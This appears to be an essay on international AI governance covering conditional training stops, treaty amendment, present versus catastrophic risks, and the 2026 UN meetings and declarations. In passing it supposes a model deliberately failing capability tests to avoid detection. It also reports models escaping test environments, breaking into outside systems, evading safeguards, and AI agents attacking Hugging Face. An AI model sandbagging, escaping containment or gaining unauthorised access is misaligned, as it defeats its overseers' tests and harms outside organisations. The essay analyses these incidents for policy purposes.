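Requiring two testers to agree prevents most false alarms, but it misses the more dangerous model 30% of the time. Adding attempts would help more than adding another tester. With 100 attempts each and a pass mark of 50, two testers would miss the more dangerous model only about 3% of the time and would almost never stop training because of the weaker one. Neither change helps if the model detects the test and fails on purpose, because it could fool every tester in the same way.

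The third institute records seven successes, so two testers have now found the ability. If the parties had to confirm this by consensus, the developer's government could veto it. Drafters could instead have the stop begin automatically after two days unless three-quarters of the parties vote to cancel it. Similarly, World Trade Organization members adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it. The United States got around that rule by blocking the appointment of appeal judges. The appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can avoid a final ruling by appealing. A government that feared a stop might likewise refuse to approve any testers, so the treaty should let existing testers stay in office until the parties agree on replacements.

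Every government must now order its developers to stop their largest training runs. It needs a law that allows it to do this, which it should have passed when it joined the treaty. Developers can save their work and resume later, so they lose time but not results. The stop applies to all developers because halting only the company with the dangerous model would give that company a strong reason to hide the model.

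Inspectors check power use and chip activity at the declared data centres. Secret training is less of a problem than under a permanent low cap. Running at 40% of top speed, a hidden site would need about 32,000 H100 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and satellites would have a good chance of finding a site that large. But a smaller site could still finish a run that was nearly complete when the stop began.

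Legal evasion is more likely. A developer could train several models just below the limit and combine them, or improve an existing model by letting it reason for longer. It could also use the new model to do research, because the rule stops only training. A company might move its work to a country outside the treaty, if it could get enough chips there. A government could exempt its military laboratories by claiming that the treaty never covered them. But it could not escape this stop by withdrawing, because the stop would end before Finke's four-month notice period did.

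Training may resume on day 91. A fixed date is easy to verify, but training could resume even if nobody had used the time well. During the stop, the developer should have secured the model against theft, and governments should have warned hospitals and power companies to repair their systems. If they have not, the parties could extend the stop once, by a two-thirds vote. A stop that lasted until everyone was satisfied would match the danger better, but one suspicious government could make it permanent.

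The next large model will probably have the same ability. If each such model triggered another 90-day stop, the rule would become a ban that nobody had agreed to. Drafters could let each ability trigger one general stop, during which safeguards would be prepared, and then require those safeguards permanently for every later model that has the ability. At the rate of progress METR currently measures, the length of task that models can complete would normally grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days, so the delay would be useful but short.

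### What flexibility costs

A government that doubts the danger has more reason to sign a conditional rule than an immediate ban, because it expects never to have to stop anything. A worried government still gains protection if it is right. In the simple decision model, a conditional rule makes K, the loss from a needless early rule, much smaller, though false alarms and testing keep it above zero. States may also find it easier to agree before they know whose company will trigger the rule.

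But they would be consenting to a duty without knowing how much it would harm them. A 90-day stop might do a country little harm, or it might come just as a rival outside the treaty was catching up. Similar uncertainty helped keep the major space powers out of the Moon Agreement. Drafters can reduce this uncertainty by limiting the length and number of stops, but the treaty would then offer less protection if the danger turns out to be worse than expected.

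Letting a treaty body change the rules also creates a constitutional problem. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were political commitments rather than law that American courts could enforce. It ruled this way partly because Congress might not be able to give an international body the power to make such law. If the parties to an AI treaty changed a threshold, the United States might therefore need a new domestic rule before the change affected American developers.

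Easy amendment can also undo a good rule. A government might propose raising the pass mark from five successes to eight just before a model from one of its own companies was due for testing. Companies would have a direct financial interest in every vote, as the whaling industry did. The treaty could allow a simple majority to tighten a limit but require three-quarters of the parties to loosen it, and could delay any loosening by a year. That would also make mistakes harder to correct. Computing thresholds become outdated as ordinary models grow, and a few cautious governments could keep an obsolete limit in force long after most experts wanted to raise it.

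## The dispute over whether present or future AI should come first

A treaty that can change later lets states postpone some decisions about future AI, but they still have to choose what to negotiate first. Diplomats have limited time, and a small country may send the same two people to every meeting on AI. Some experts and governments would spend that time on harms AI already causes, such as wrongful refusals of welfare benefits. Others would start with severe risks from more capable models. A third group thinks the same rules and institutions can often address both.

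### The case for starting with present harms

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people work. Companies may improve their models quickly, but hospitals and banks adopt them slowly because they must reorganise work, retrain staff and satisfy safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give governments time to deal with problems as they appear. If they are right, discrimination, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power deserve more attention than superintelligence.

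They favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand failures and attacks. Repairing hospital software, for example, is useful whether or not superintelligence is near. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because a failure at one of those companies could then affect everyone.

The argument about slow adoption is more convincing for jobs than for hacking, because a model can do damage before many organisations have adopted it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to one developer, OpenAI.

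Human rights groups add that affected people often notice failures first. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics as saying that organisations working with marginalised people hear soonest from those harmed by AI. Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that a UN summit on AI in July had listened mainly to industry.

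Some critics also see the emphasis on extinction as a preoccupation of rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that this emphasis encourages investment in the digital economy while ignoring people who are already suffering. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which was a serious problem even before today's language models. The paper questions whether existential risk should come first, but does not dismiss it.

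Some governments of developing countries do not share this view. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia were among 27 countries that agreed in 2024 that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Many developing countries also want better access to AI, a separate priority from preventing harm. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, estimates that 2.2 billion people are still offline.

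### The case for starting with severe risks

Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries must cooperate against catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also warned of biological weapons and loss of control.

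The main reason to put such risks first is that some harm cannot be undone, which is also the reason Scher and colleagues give for banning superintelligence. A government can repay people whom it wrongly denied benefits, but it could not reverse an engineered pandemic.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The paper *Big bang, low bar* counters that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This is a good argument for research and monitoring, but a weaker one for expensive restrictions when nobody knows how likely the outcome is.

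By late 2026 people who feared severe risks could also point to real incidents in which models had escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first.

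Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than to existential risk. But a duty to contain models during tests would make sense under either explanation, because the incidents harmed outsiders.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

People can support such a duty without agreeing on what the incidents show about the future. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreement on what to do without agreement on the deeper reasons. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. Such agreements are suitable when people need to address a problem urgently and are unlikely to resolve their disagreements soon.

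Stix and Maas suggest four areas where people worried about present and future AI could support the same policies:

- norms for researchers whose work others could misuse
- international regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate against disinformation
- protection of citizens against surveillance and manipulation

One supporter of a limit on manipulation might fear that companies will exploit consumers this year, while another might fear that a future government will use AI to make its values permanent. Neither has to persuade the other, and the rule does not depend on a forecast of AI progress, so it may last longer.

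Stix and Maas also argue that divided experts have less influence. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By contrast, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced the field of nanotechnology to a caricature. These cases are suggestive, but many other things affected the outcomes, including what the superpowers wanted.

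Stix and Maas admit that an agreement of this kind can break down when AI changes, and that it can end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They consider vagueness the worst danger, because everyone can endorse "responsible AI development" without promising to do anything. They would rather see agreement on something like a certification scheme with named tests.

The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, address both present and future dangers. They call for urgent action on military AI and catastrophic weapons, surveillance and discrimination, and data centres' use of electricity and water. Their agenda shows that these concerns are compatible, but not which one negotiators should take up first.

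Incident reporting looks like the best candidate for a shared policy, but much depends on how a treaty defines an incident. If faulty software stopped welfare payments to 20,000 people and a frontier model escaped from a test environment without harming anyone, a human rights group would mainly want to know about the first event and Bengio about the second. If the treaty covered only "serious safety incidents", a government could leave out the welfare case. Drafters would have to include both kinds explicitly to serve both groups.

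On some questions, the two sides want incompatible rules. A government that wants local companies to adapt AI to their own languages may want developers to publish model weights, while one that fears biological weapons may want the weights of the most capable models kept secret. If the same model is useful both for local adaptation and for making biological weapons, no wording of a rule on its weights can satisfy both governments.

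### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Many people who put present harms first say that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens among the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

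Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

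The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
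| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The only change in the table that remained significant after correction was the rise of 0.18, which is in the opposite direction. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

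The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms, but they could not show how years of campaigning affect governments. Negotiating time is also more limited than concern. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but the experts drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons have only 20 meeting days over two years, and a day they spend on one issue is unavailable for another.

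*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, accepting that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but noting that they do not settle what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

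### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

The international AI summits offer some evidence about official agendas. The first, Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, concentrated on frontier AI, but *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) also mentioned inclusive growth and human rights.

Six months later, governments meeting in Seoul gave equal priority to "safety, innovation and inclusivity", in the words of the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the Paris meeting dropped the earlier focus on safety and widened participation to about 100 countries. India called the next summit, in New Delhi in February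 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

The agenda broadened after the Bletchley summit, which suggests that talk of catastrophe had not crowded out everything else. During the same period, the Council of Europe finished its AI convention, which mainly concerns human rights, so attention to frontier AI did not stop that work.

However, the broader agenda did not necessarily help people whom AI had harmed. RUSI calls the Paris summit a successful fundraiser for President Macron. The summit's final statement promised "sustainable and inclusive" AI. Its signatories included China, India, Kenya and Nigeria (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), but the United States and Britain declined to sign. Investment and national competition may therefore have taken more time away from present and future risks than either kind of risk took from the other. Summit titles and declarations are only a rough guide, because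 they do not show how much time officials spent on each subject.

### What states discussed in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, just after the scientific panel published its preliminary findings. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This made it much more representative than the early summits, but it could not adopt binding rules.

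The ITU's AI for Good summit took place in the same city that week. The ITU also launched a commission to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. An open letter complained that civil society and academics had no seats.

Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. ITU officials put more hope in technical standards, which can spread through markets without a treaty. One project would turn an ITU standard for evaluating general-purpose models into a shared testing system.

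Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped establish the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that states can review the two bodies only in 2027 or 2028. Member states can still propose General Assembly resolutions at any time. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants the UN to concentrate on problems that countries cannot handle alone, such as monitoring AI incidents.

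### The leaders' call of September 2026

World leaders paid much more attention to frontier AI that autumn. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, has three parts. As published by the President of the Republic of Finland, it asks:

- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators
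- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain scientific expertise
- UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds

The text justifies these steps by both past events and possible future ones. It says that AI systems have recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It also warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which is one concern of developing countries. But it does not mention discrimination, surveillance or workers. People who fear that attention to frontier AI displaces those subjects could reasonably cite this text as evidence, though the July attack on Hugging Face may explain the change in attention better than any campaign about extinction.

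The first 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Hindustan Times listed France, the United States and China among the absentees at the launch. France has since joined, but the United States and China have not.

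Leaders from 31 countries discussed the next steps online on 28 October. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, a Romanian news report, says experts from interested states will study possible international mechanisms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for sharing reports of incidents, including near misses, which aviation authorities study to prevent accidents.

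Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report, notes that the states pushing hardest for global controls mostly use frontier AI rather than host its developers. These states therefore have a strong interest in rules on developers, and such rules burden them less. But because they mostly don't host the developers, they cannot carry out the most important part of their own proposal.

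### The United States, China and the hotline

The Security Council met on AI and international security two days after the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). France called for an international framework.

The United States opposed a global regulator. According to The Irish Times, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said that international discussions must not "drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. Trump explained his reluctance to cooperate closely with China by saying that the United States was "leading by a lot". A country that expects to stay ahead has less reason to accept limits, although a lead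 would not protect it from an accident in its own laboratories.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global framework based on consensus "at an early date" and accused a few powers of trying to monopolise technology by forming exclusive groups. China's support for a UN framework is significant, but China has given up little by offering it so far. A framework based on consensus could give China a veto, and American opposition makes a binding text unlikely. China also did not join the Finnish and Norwegian call, and it abstained in October's vote on autonomous weapons.

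| Government or group | Position on global rules | Steps in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes global governance and prefers sharing best practices | Agreed an incident channel with China |
| China | Supports a UN framework based on consensus | Agreed an incident channel with the United States |
| Signatories of the September call | Want to explore an international institution | Asked experts to study possible mechanisms |
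| Singapore, also a signatory | Wants to explore a UN framework convention | Proposed a pilot for incident reports |

The two powers agreed on the channel, often called a hotline, at a summit in Washington that same week. They also set up a regular dialogue on AI and decided to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China refers to "AI incidents" and the United States to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The American wording therefore does not limit the channel to future AI.

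If AI agents from the United States or China broke into the other country's power grid, the victim might suspect a deliberate attack. A quick explanation over a hotline might stop it from retaliating. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. Trump and Xi were due to pursue the idea at a summit of Pacific economies on 18 and 19 November.

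The American government may also lack the information it would need to send. An opinion article in Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, points out that no federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, although some states have such laws. In September, the White House agreed voluntary safety measures with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but the measures include no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadline.

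### The Paris call of November 2026

France organised a newer declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, along with ten companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not.

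The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and be able to shut their systems down. Signatories will also work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) says the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. It found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement.

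*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the Red Lines campaign, said the text lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, agreed with its contents but told Global News that it would not work without regulators to follow up. His objection applies equally to voluntary promises about present harms, such as discrimination in hiring.

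### Do rules on frontier AI protect incumbents?

Critics of frontier rules say the rules serve the companies that already lead. Hoes and Gilardi mention a common version of this charge, that talk of existential risk suits technology companies. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest danger was an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more use of open-source AI. His company hosts open models, so he too has a commercial interest in the outcome.

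Safety rules can protect incumbents because some compliance costs are the same for every company. Suppose tests and audits cost $10 million per model. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller company might give up, even if its model is no more dangerous than the larger company's.

Revenue thresholds like California's reduce this effect. Public institutes could also test models for free or set fees in proportion to revenue. A company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad. Many of the scientists who asked for an international body in October have no frontier model to sell, and they criticised voluntary commitments that the largest companies had accepted.

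The charge is harder to answer for open models. Nobody can recall every copy of a model whose weights are public, so a strict shutdown rule would favour companies that keep their weights private. People who fear catastrophe reply that the rule should prevent the release of dangerous models precisely because they cannot be recalled. That defence is reasonable for models with proven dangerous abilities, but it would not justify banning open models no more capable than those already in circulation.

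Incumbents can also gain an advantage by helping write the standards. The ITU's commission gave seats to several large companies and none to civil society. A state-backed Chinese institute leads the ITU project on model testing, so the same concern applies to governments that already have strong AI industries. A test that suits the leading developers' models could disadvantage their rivals even if the law exempted every small developer.
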